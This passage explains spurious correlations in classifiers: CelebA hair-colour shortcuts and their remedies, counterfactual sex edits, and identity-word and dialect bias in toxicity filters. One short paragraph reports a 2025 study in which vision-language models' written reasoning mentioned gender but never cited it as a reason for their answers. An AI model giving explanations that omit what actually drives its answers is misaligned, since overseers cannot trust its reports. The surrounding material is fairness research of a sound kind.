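In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, an image network, on this task and measured its accuracy for each of the four groups. Its average accuracy on the test photographs was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the four, was 41.1%. Blond men make up 0.9% of the photographs, so a network that mislabelled all of them could still score 99.1% overall.

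Worst-group accuracy on the training photographs was 99.9%. The network had apparently memorised the 1,387 blond men as exceptions to its general rule, which still misclassified most blond men in new photographs.

### Giving blond men more weight

The simplest remedy, reweighting, multiplies each photograph's loss by

w_g = 1 / (share of group g in the training data).

This comes to 117 for a blond man, 7.1 for a blond woman, 2.4 for a non-blond man and 2.3 for a non-blond woman. All four groups then count equally, and sex no longer predicts hair colour in the weighted data. Sagawa and colleagues got the same effect by drawing photographs from each group with equal probability. A cruder version, subsampling, discards photographs until every group is the size of the smallest, leaving 5,548 of the 162,770.

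Reweighting sets the weights in advance. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, adjusts them during training so that the group with the highest loss counts most. It looks for the network that solves

min_θ max_g L_g(θ),

where θ stands for all the numbers in the network that training can change and L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g. An earlier algorithm simply picked the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. Theirs gives every group a share q_g, and the shares add up to 1. At each step the program draws a group g and a photograph from it, computes the loss ℓ on that photograph, and makes two updates:

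q_g ← q_g · exp(η_q · ℓ), then divide every share by the sum of the shares

θ ← θ − η_θ · q_g · ∇ℓ

The two η are step sizes, and ∇ℓ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Suppose all four shares start at 0.25, η_q is 0.1, and the program picks a photo of a blond man on which the loss is 2. His group's share rises to 0.25 × e^0.2 = 0.305. Dividing by the new total brings it to 0.289 and lowers the other three to 0.237. If blond men keep having higher losses than the other groups, their share keeps growing, and so does their effect on the network.

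At first this made no difference on CelebA. Once a network has memorised its training photographs, the loss is close to zero in every group, so there is no worst group left to improve. Sagawa and colleagues therefore had to prevent a perfect fit, either by stopping training early or by adding a strong penalty on large weights, which makes it harder to memorise individual cases.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
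|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, usual penalty | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO, usual penalty | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With the strong penalty, neither network could fit all the training photographs. With ordinary training, accuracy on the rare group's training photographs fell to 40.4%. Group DRO kept it at 93.4% but lost a little accuracy on the other groups.

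After a wider search for good settings, group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% and reweighting reached 83.3%, while both had an average accuracy of 92.9%. Each worst-group figure is uncertain by two to three points, so CelebA alone is weak evidence that group DRO is better. A language task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, provides stronger evidence. On that task, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%, while reweighting lowered it to 64.8%.

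### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed a remedy that needs much less computation. They train a network in the ordinary way, so it still learns the shortcut. They then freeze the rest of the network and replace its last layer with a new one, fitted on a small set of photographs in which all four groups are the same size.

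For CelebA, the researchers took these photographs from the validation set, using all 182 blond men and 182 people from each of the other three groups, for a total of 728. They fitted the layer using logistic regression on the network's features, with a penalty that encouraged it to drop irrelevant ones. They repeated the fit on ten random selections and averaged the results. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, about the same as with group DRO, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

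A new last layer cannot add information that the frozen features lack, so the features from ordinary training must already encode men's hair colour fairly well. Most of the fault therefore lies in the original last layer, which gives too much weight to cues to sex.

Kirichenko and colleagues found the same pattern with birds. They trained a network on composite pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on a test set that included birds over the wrong background, but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its answers.

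Retraining the last layer does not work equally well for every shortcut. When the researchers combined a very easy cue with a much harder one, and made the easy cue perfectly reliable in training, a new last layer could not recover the harder feature well. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves a classifier susceptible to spurious correlations.

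Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining the last layer helps mainly because the new data are better balanced across groups. Other researchers had reported that it helped even when the new photographs were as unbalanced as the old ones. In the 2025 experiments, retraining gave no improvement over ordinary training when the new data had the same group balance as the training data, and large improvements when the balance was better. Two methods that seemed to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. The experiments did not support the researchers' first hypothesis, that fresh photographs give a better last layer because features bunch together only on photographs the network has already seen. Retraining the last layer is a way to use balanced data with little computation.

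The remedies differ in how many photographs need a label for sex as well as for hair. The table also includes Just Train Twice, which trains one network, then trains a second with more weight on the photographs the first got wrong, on the assumption that these probably belong to the rare group. The reweighting scores are from Sagawa and colleagues. The rest are from Kirichenko and colleagues, who gave no average for subsampling.

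| Method | Sex labels on training photographs | Sex labels on validation photographs | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | none | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | none | to choose settings | 88.0% | 81.1% |
| Reweighting | all | to choose settings | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Subsampling | all | to choose settings | – | 85.6% |
| Group DRO | all | to choose settings | 92.9% | 88.9% |
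| Last-layer retraining | none | to choose settings and fit the layer | 91.3% | 88.3% |

None of these methods requires a person's sex once the classifier is in use, unlike the separate thresholds that Hardt and colleagues recommend. But all except ordinary training require some sex labels during development, and someone has to suspect that sex is the shortcut before collecting those labels.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

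Worst-group accuracy on CelebA has risen little since 2019. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared twelve methods in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. The best method that uses sex labels on every training photograph scored 91.0%. Their own method, which uses sex labels only on validation photographs, scored 90.4%, and group DRO scored 89.3%. If blond men are still the worst group, each one classified correctly adds 0.56 points, so the gap between 89.3% and 91.0% is about three men. Since 2019, methods have improved mainly by needing fewer labels.

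Jo and colleagues' method weights each training photograph by how closely its features resemble those of validation photographs with the same hair label. These validation photographs come mostly from the rare groups, so training photographs that resemble them count more. The method also helps with wrong labels, since a mislabelled photograph usually looks unlike the others with its label.

Wrong labels do more harm to methods that focus on high losses, because a mislabelled photograph also has a high loss. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels at random, group DRO's score fell from 89.3% to 66.9%, while their own method's fell from 90.4% to 87.6%. This may be because of the group sizes, since flipping a tenth of the labels would mark about 6,700 non-blond men as blond and leave only about 1,250 blond men correctly labelled. CelebA's actual error rate is unknown, but even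 a low one could put many mislabelled photographs in the small group of blond men.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *HSFM* (2026), for example, uses a reduced version of CelebA with 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women in the training set. A method that scores well on CelebA also may not do well on other tasks. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) judged CelebA a valid benchmark because ordinary training fails on it, it separates good methods from bad, and its results tend to agree with those from benchmarks of similar difficulty. But CelebA results correlated only mildly with results on the bird pictures, and the best method on the bird pictures was second worst on another benchmark.

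General-purpose models can now answer the hair question without training on CelebA's labels, and they make different errors. *SpurLens* (2025) asked Qwen2-VL, an open image-and-text model, whether the person in each photograph had blond hair. The model correctly classified 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, but only 81.7% of non-blond men and 74.8% of non-blond women. Blond men are no longer the group with the highest error rate, because the model calls too many non-blond people blond, especially women. Some of these errors may come from the labels, since the researchers found that hair colour was often ambiguous where the model and the label disagreed.

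A model's explanation does not reliably show whether it used sex. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (2025) examined the reasoning that such models write before answering the hair question. Many mentioned the person's gender, but none gave it as a reason for the answer.

### Editing a person's sex

Some researchers have edited photographs to test a classifier, because worst-group accuracy cannot show how its output would change if the same person looked like the other sex. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) edited photographs to change a hair classifier's score and measured how the same edits affected the score of a separate "male" classifier. With ordinary training, edits that raised the blond score lowered the male score. With group DRO, the link was about half as strong and ran in the opposite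 direction, so edits that raised the blond score slightly raised the male score.

In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, which first appeared in 2024, Jung, Yu and colleagues edited the person's sex directly. They took 720 CelebA test photographs, 180 from each of the four groups, including all 180 blond men in the test set. They then gave the image editor InstructPix2Pix the instruction "turn the woman into a man" or "turn the man into a woman".

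Five people compared each edited face with the original, using a list of ten features: facial hair, Adam's apple, skin texture, jawline, chin, brow ridge, cheekbones, lips, hairline and make-up. Make-up is not a sex characteristic, but it was included because the editor tended to remove it when making a woman look like a man, and excluding every such pair would have removed too many. The team kept a pair if at least three of the five people judged it correct. Of the 720 pairs, 230 passed, and these form the test set CelebA-CF. The team built a second set from another face collection, LFW, with smiling as the label, and kept 144 of 632 pairs.

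Five new annotators then checked the 230 pairs. They found that the edit had correctly changed the person's apparent sex in 96.5% of the pairs and had preserved blond hair, grey hair and smiling in 96.0% on average.

Jung and colleagues measured the flip rate on the 230 pairs and the equalised-odds gap on the ordinary test set. They define the gap as the larger of two differences between men and women, one in true positive rate and the other in false positive rate. An ordinarily trained network had a flip rate of 10.26% and a gap of 47.10 percentage points.

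The obvious way to reduce flips is to train the network to give identical answers on edited pairs. This method, called counterfactual pairing, adds a term to the loss:

λ · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

Here x is a training photograph, x′ is the same photograph after the edit, and f is the network's output before it becomes a probability. The term is zero when the two outputs match, and λ sets how strongly the term penalises a mismatch. Pairing reduced the flip rate to 2.53%, but the equalised-odds gap rose slightly to 51.01 points.

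### Why the gap remained

The edit changes the jaw, brow and beard but is meant to leave the hair unchanged. Hair length correlates with sex in CelebA, so a network that can no longer use the face can use hair length instead. Suppose a classifier labels hair blond only when it is both light and long. Editing the face never changes its label, so its flip rate is zero and it passes the counterfactual test. But if 90% of blond women and 10% of blond men have long hair, it correctly labels 90% of the blond women and only 10% of the blond men, which is an equalised-odds gap of 80 points.

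Jung and colleagues proved a limit on how large this gap can be. In a slightly simplified notation, let A be the person's sex, Y the true hair label, C the visible hair colour and H the visible hair length, with Ŷ = 1 for the answer "blond". They assume that hair length is correlated with sex but that the sex characteristics in the picture do not cause it. For any classifier whose answers never change with the edit,

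|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)| ≤ Σ_c P(C = c | Y = y) · max_{h,h′} |P(Ŷ = 1 | c, h) − P(Ŷ = 1 | c, h′)|.

The left side is the gap between men and women with the same true label. The right side is the most that changing hair length could alter the probability of a "blond" answer at each visible hair colour c, averaged over the hair colours of people with that label. If hair length doesn't affect the answers, the right side is zero and so is the gap.

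Such a classifier can respond only to hair colour and hair length. The proof assumes that hair colour looks alike in men and women with the same label, so only their hair lengths can differ. It then pairs women's hair lengths with men's and averages the differences in the classifier's answers, and this average cannot be larger than the largest single difference.

The theorem gives a ceiling on the gap but does not predict its size. In the example with light and long hair, the ceiling is 100 points if all blond hair looks light, while the gap is 80. If men and women had the same hair lengths, the same classifier would have no gap. The theorem also does not cover a gap that arises because short blond hair is harder to recognise.

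This result qualifies earlier work by Anthis and Veitch. Their 2023 paper, *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, sets out conditions under which counterfactual fairness also gives equal rates across groups. Counterfactual fairness requires that a decision would have been the same if the person's sex had been different. Jung and colleagues accept that those conditions can hold for tables of personal records. In a photograph, however, "sex" means a set of visible features, and other visible features can be correlated with them without being caused by them. Someone could object that being a man does lead people, through social norms, to cut their hair short, so a proper edit should also shorten the hair. On that view, the classifier has not really passed a counterfactual test for sex, because the edit is too narrow.

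### Testing hair length directly

To check the explanation, the team edited hair length in 160 of the photographs, 40 from each group. They painted strokes by hand where hair should be added or removed, and an image generator turned the strokes into realistic pictures. The edits changed the ordinary network's output for 15.27% of these photographs and the output of the network trained with pairing for 20.37%. Pairing seems to have made the network rely more on hair length and less on the face.

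The difference amounts to about eight photographs. Some flips may also be reasonable, because shortening someone's hair removes part of the evidence about its colour. The researchers got cleaner evidence from an artificial dataset. They added one kind of visual noise to small pictures to represent sex and another to represent hair length, so that they could control how often the two occurred together. The equalised-odds gap under pairing grew as the two occurred together more often, although the flip rate stayed low.

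Hair length is probably not the only substitute. The team trained small classifiers on the features of the network trained with pairing, and these detected hats with 72.6% accuracy, fringes with 68.1% and hair length with 64.9%. The network does not necessarily rely on everything it encodes, but hats would be a useful shortcut. According to *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024), more than 8% of the non-blond people in CelebA are bald or wear a hat, compared with about 0.05% of the blond people. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) lists make-up, lipstick and the absence of a beard among other possible shortcuts for the same task.

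### Correcting both measures

Jung and colleagues then proposed a method that improves both measures. It uses distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher), here an ordinarily trained network. For each pair, the program averages the teacher's internal representations of the original and the edited photograph, and the student learns to match that average for both photographs. Averaging removes much of the teacher's response to sex. Imitating the teacher is meant to stop the student from relying on hair length instead, because the teacher relies on hair length less than a network trained with pairing does.

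| Training method | Accuracy | Flip rate when sex changes | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.53% | 10.26% | 47.10 |
| Ordinary, with edited photographs added | 95.41% | 4.65% | 44.71 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10% | 2.53% | 51.01 |
| Reweighting | 95.16% | 5.50% | 24.21 |
| Distillation | 93.08% | 4.44% | 13.23 |

Distillation had by far the smallest gap and the lowest flip rate for hair length, at 10.85%. Its teacher's flip rate was 15.27%, so imitation alone cannot explain the improvement. The choice of teacher matters, though. When the teacher was a network trained with pairing, the student's gap was 34.49 points.

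Distillation's lower accuracy means about 490 more mistakes on the 19,962 test photographs. Most of these extra mistakes may be avoidable. Without the full method's pairing term, accuracy was 94.12% and the gap was 14.11 points. Reweighting takes even less work because it needs no edited photographs. It halved both the flip rate and the gap, and lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Jung and colleagues write that methods aimed at equal error rates have little effect on flips, which fits their LFW results better than these hair-colour results.

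A low flip rate also does not mean the answers are right. On the edited CelebA faces, the network trained with pairing was right 75.2% of the time, slightly less often than the ordinary network (77.2%). The distilled network was right 90.1% of the time.

### How much a small test set can show

With 230 pairs, the flip rates correspond to about 24 flips for ordinary training, 10 for distillation and 6 for pairing. Pairing clearly reduced flips compared with ordinary training, but the difference of four flips between pairing and distillation could easily be chance. The filter rejected 80% of the edits that started from a man and 57% of those that started from a woman, so about two thirds of the remaining pairs show women turned into men. Many of those edits also removed make-up, so some flips may be a response to make-up rather than to the face.

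The equalised-odds gap uses the full test set, but the true positive rate for men depends on just 180 people, which makes the gap subject to sampling error. The gap also varies between training runs. Over four runs, the ordinary network's gap had a standard deviation of 5.6 points, more than the 3.9 points by which pairing appeared to widen it. The gap was also larger with pairing on LFW (8.74 points against 7.66) and on the artificial dataset (33.23 against 27.46), so pairing may widen the gap, but the CelebA results alone do not establish this. The evidence that pairing failed to close the gap is much stronger. So is the evidence that distillation reduced it, because the fall from 47 points to 13 is far larger than the sampling error or the variation between runs.

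## Toxicity classifiers that react to identity words and dialect

A toxicity classifier scores a comment by how likely people are to find it abusive. Websites use the score to delete comments, hold them back or pass them to a human moderator. Early classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences that named a group, such as gay people, and flagged tweets in African American English more often than other tweets. Text is easier to edit than a photograph, so researchers could test directly for reliance on a single word by changing "gay" to "straight" and leaving every other word as it was. Reliance on dialect has been much harder to test and correct.

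### Why "I am a gay man" looked toxic

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man".

Word counts explain most of this. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, and about 9.6% of comments were toxic. By Bayes' rule, a comment containing "gay" was toxic with probability 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005, or about 58%. The same calculation gives about 11% for "black" and 12% for "white", only slightly above the 9.6% average. These figures are rough because the published frequencies are rounded. The collection therefore linked toxicity strongly to sexual orientation but barely to race. A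 network that used the surrounding words well would not need to rely on the word "gay", but there were too few harmless comments containing it to force the network to distinguish harmless uses from toxic ones.

A random test sample has the same imbalance, so Dixon and colleagues generated 77,000 sentences from templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". Half were toxic, and every identity term appeared in the same contexts. For each term t they computed the false positive rate, FPR_t, and added up the distances from the overall rate:

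Σ_t |FPR − FPR_t|.

They then added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all harmless, so that comments containing the affected terms were toxic no more often than other comments of the same length. This lowered the sum by 29%, whereas adding 4,620 random passages raised it by 5%. The network's AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic comment higher than a random harmless one, barely changed, from 0.960 to 0.959.

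### African American English

Many Black Americans and some other people use African American English, which has its own vocabulary and grammar. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective API, a widely used toxicity filter from Google's sister company Jigsaw. The filter gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

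The researchers examined two collections of tweets that others had used to train hate-speech filters. Twitter accounts rarely state the owner's race, so the researchers used a model that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English. This estimate correlated with the label "offensive" in one collection (0.42) and with "abusive" in the other (0.35). The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on African American English and white-aligned English, meaning tweets whose wording the dialect model associates with white Americans.

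| Training collection | Measure | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | Other tweets wrongly called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 24,783 tweets | Accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| 99,996 tweets | Other tweets wrongly called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| 99,996 tweets | Accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |

The first classifier was more accurate on African American English even though it wrongly called 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect offensive. These mistakes are included in its total error rate of 5.7%, so at most 12% of the test tweets in the dialect (0.057 / 0.463) can have lacked the "offensive" label. With so few of these tweets, a classifier that calls nearly everything offensive will match the labels most of the time. The collection's makers found the tweets by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, which may partly explain the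 imbalance.

On a separate collection of 56 million tweets, both classifiers were more than twice as likely to give these labels to tweets in African American English. Among users who had stated their race, the first classifier was 1.5 times as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive. These tweets had no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups' tweets are equally toxic on average. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

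Annotators contribute to the problem because they usually see a tweet without knowing who wrote it. Sap and colleagues asked paid workers to judge 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the text, another also saw the estimated dialect, and a third saw the text and the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, workers answered "yes" 42.5% of the time with the text alone, 33.1% with the dialect and 30.1% with the race. The last two groups also read that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority uses them, so the experiment measures the combined effect of the information and the advice. Some workers may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

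Toxicity labels also vary with annotators' beliefs. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Adding harmless sentences that contain "gay" to the training data can correct the imbalance around that word, because the labels there are mostly accurate. Adding harmless sentences in African American English works less well, because annotators may label those toxic too.

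### Integrated gradients

Feature attribution divides a classifier's score among the parts of its input and can show which word caused a high score. One way to do this is to use the gradient, the rate at which the score rises when an input number rises slightly. However, the gradient can miss an input's contribution if the score has stopped rising. Suppose the score equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so none of the score would be attributed to x, even though raising x from 0 to 2 raised the score from 0 to 1.

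Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by averaging the gradient over the whole route from a neutral input, called the baseline, to the actual input. Their method, integrated gradients, gives input number i the credit

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

Here F is the classifier's score, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the route and 0 for the second. Its average is ½, so multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a credit of 1, which equals the full change in the score.

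A text network represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. The usual baseline sets all these numbers to zero, and a word's credit is the sum of the credits of its numbers. In practice, a program approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 evenly spaced points.

The credits always add up to the change in score:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′).

This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. If a comment scores 0.90 and the baseline scores 0.05, the credits for the words add up to 0.85. A word that lowers the score can have negative credit.

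Many routes lead from the baseline to the input, and each divides the credit differently. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it gives equal credit to inputs that play identical roles and have equal values. They argued that no other single route always does so. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and prove the method is unique under other sets of conditions.

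### Two words that matter only together

A filter might score a comment as f = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is 1 if the comment contains an identity word, x₂ is 1 if it contains an insult, and each is otherwise 0. For a comment with both words, integrated gradients starts from a baseline of 0 for both inputs and raises them together to 1, so both equal α at each point along the path. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which averages ½ as α goes from 0 to 1, so the identity word gets a credit of ½. The insult also gets ½, and the two credits add up to the score of 1, even though neither word alone would raise the score.

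A simpler method multiplies each input by its gradient at the end of the route. Both gradients there are 1, so each word gets a credit of 1, and the credits add up to 2, twice the score.

Credits can be misleading even when they add up correctly. We can compare f with a second filter, g = (x₁ + x₂)/2, which raises the score for each word separately.

| Comment contains | Score from f | Score from g |
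|---|---|---|
| Neither word | 0 | 0 |
| Identity word only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Insult only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both words | 1 | 1 |

For a comment containing both words, integrated gradients gives the identity word a credit of ½ under either filter, even though only g would penalise a harmless mention of the group. Someone checking for that fault should therefore compute credits on harmless comments, where the identity word gets 0 under f and ½ under g.

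### Black pixels get no credit

For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the baseline because it shows no object. But the formula multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its distance from the baseline, so a black pixel gets zero credit no matter how much the network relies on it. At the same average gradient, a nearly black pixel with brightness 10 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 gets a twentieth of the credit of a pixel with brightness 200.

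This matters for portraits because dark hair and dark skin carry information that a classifier can use. A hair-colour classifier might output "not blond" because it detects black hair, yet a credit map with a black baseline would leave the hair almost blank. If a gender classifier relied on skin tone, the map could understate that reliance for dark-skinned people in particular. A white baseline would shift the problem to white and very pale pixels.

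### Swapping the identity word

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used a more direct test, replacing an identity word with another and scoring the comment again. Their measure for a comment x is

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swapped versions x′,

and the gap for a collection is the average over its comments. They used only comments of at most ten words, because swaps are more likely to make sense in short texts.

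Their ordinary network, trained on Wikipedia comments, gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. They compared it with three remedies. Blindness replaces every listed identity word with the same marker. Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the identity words swapped and the labels unchanged. Pairing penalises the network for scoring a comment and its swapped copy differently, like the counterfactual pairing used on hair-colour networks. The table shows the gaps for harmless comments from another forum.

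| Method | Gap, 35 words used in training | Gap, held-out terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Pairing, strongest setting | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

All the methods had an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964. Blindness and pairing nearly eliminated the gap for words on the list but barely reduced it for other words. A filter that uses blindness can also pass the swap test and still serve its users badly, since at a threshold of 0.5 it would flag both harmless sentences.

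Swapping one identity word for another should sometimes change a classifier's output. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in "That's so gay" removes a common insult, and "white power" does not mean the same as "black power". Garg and colleagues call these asymmetric counterfactuals. They expected them mainly in toxic comments, so they measured the gap separately for toxic and harmless comments and based their conclusions on the harmless ones.

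The network trained with the strongest pairing penalty missed 83 toxic comments with identity words that the ordinary network had caught, and caught 20 that the ordinary network had missed. One of the researchers judged that swapping the identity word should matter in 27 of the 83. Applying the penalty only to harmless training comments did not solve this, because the network learned similar embeddings for all the listed words and so stopped distinguishing them in toxic comments too.

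### Penalising credit during training

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, turned integrated gradients from a diagnosis into a remedy. They added a penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σ_i (a_i − t_i)².

Here a_i is the credit of word i, t_i is its target credit, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They set the target to 0 for listed identity words and left other words unpenalised. Computing credits throughout training increased training time from 1 minute to 30, or to 6 with a coarser approximation.

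| Method | "I am gay" | "I am straight" | Accuracy on Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.915 | 0.085 | 95.5% |
| Attribution penalty | 0.141 | 0.144 | 95.8% |

The average credit for "gay" on the test comments fell from 0.272 to zero. On template sentences like those of Dixon and colleagues, the summed differences in false positive rates fell from 2.77 to 0.01. Replacing identity words with a marker removed these differences entirely but lowered accuracy to 93.9% and AUC from 0.948 to 0.904. Garg and colleagues had found no such loss when they replaced identity words in similar comments, so the loss may depend on the data or the training.

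Liu and Avci also tried giving ten times more weight to every comment with an identity word. The average credit for "gay" rose to 0.353, probably because this gave more weight to the toxic comments as well as the harmless ones. Reweighting worked better on hair colour because the weights there were based on both the label and sex.

The penalty also makes the network disregard identity words used as insults, and someone must write the list of words in advance.

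### One sentence under both tests

Both methods indicate that the ordinary network relies on the word "gay" when it scores "I am gay" for toxicity. Integrated gradients assigns most of the score of 0.915 to that word, and replacing it with "straight" lowers the score by 0.83. After training with the penalty, the scores for the two sentences differ by only 0.003.

Integrated gradients, however, compares "gay" with a blank embedding, while the swap compares it with "straight". If "straight" lowers the score, the swap will show a larger difference than "gay" causes alone. If a filter penalises every identity word equally, swapping them won't change the score, but attribution can still detect the penalty. The blind network of Garg and colleagues, for example, gave its identity marker a score of 0.54 with no other words present. With either method, a person still has to decide whether a word should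 affect the score.

### Why dialect is harder

A single word can identify a dialect, but the evidence is usually spread across several words and the grammar that joins them. Suppose a harmless sentence in standard English scores 5%, and its version in African American English has ten small differences, each of which raises the log odds of toxicity by 0.3. Together they multiply the odds by e³, or about 20, and raise the score to 51%. Undoing any one difference lowers the score only to 44%. A word-swap test would show ten small effects, and an attribution map would assign small shares of the score to many parts of the sentence.

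Sap and colleagues tested whether single words explained the correlations between African American English and the labels. For each word in turn, they left out all the tweets that contained it. Almost all the correlations remained, but in the larger collection the dialect's correlation with the label "hateful" fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when they left out tweets containing either of two spellings of the n-word that are common in African American English.

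Grammar is even harder to put on a list. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open language models were more likely to continue a text in standard English, even after a passage in the dialect. The strongest trigger was negative concord, where two negatives express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". The paper did not test moderation, but its result shows why an attribution penalty needs more than a list of words. Penalizing "nobody" would miss the construction, and penalizing "ass" would also hide real insults.

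A swap test for dialect has to rewrite the whole sentence, which may also change its tone or meaning. The 2026 study therefore kept only rewritten examples that annotators found natural and on which the models' predictions were stable. Even a perfect rewrite would not change the labels, so a classifier corrected using such rewrites could seem less accurate because it disagreed with biased annotators.

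### Recent audits

Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services in 2024. In a swap test with 34 pairs of terms, replacing the majority term with "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average. Terms for women and Black people had comparatively small effects, and OpenAI's service was the least biased overall. Using SHAP, an attribution method that masks words in many combinations and averages each word's effect, the researchers found that words such as "gay", "muslim" and "jews" were among the main contributors to false positives. The old imbalance also remains in research data. In one of the study's four datasets, people had labelled 85% of the sentences with neutral identity terms as hate speech.

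Swapping identity words did not explain all of the false positives. On one dataset, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, although only half were toxic. It also had very high false positive rates for sentences about Muslims, yet swapping the word "Muslim" had little effect. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have been responsible. If so, swapping has the same limitation here as with dialect, because it tests only the words that someone thought to change.

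The researchers read a sample of the false positives and attributed between 1% and 7% of them to dialect, depending on the service. They had not selected the sentences by dialect, so these percentages don't measure how often the services flag African American English. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) compared the scores that toxic-bert, an open model, gave to African American English and standard English. The average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English, and the average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high.

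Many newer filters are language models that check a chatbot's inputs or outputs. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested three such filters on web sentences that simpler filters had flagged.

| Filter | Sentences mentioning cisgender people flagged | Sentences mentioning transgender people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
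| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These differences may come from other features of the sentences rather than the identity words, since a plain list of sexual terms also flagged 76.8% of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5% of those about cisgender people. Still, in a smaller sample chosen to include many disagreements between systems, two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the material that the language-model filters flagged.

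A swap test avoids much of this uncertainty. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) ran such a test on four language models. On a standard hate-speech test, each model scored above 0.95 in balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on hateful and harmless text. The swap test found severe differences in how the models treated different target groups, which the high scores did not show.

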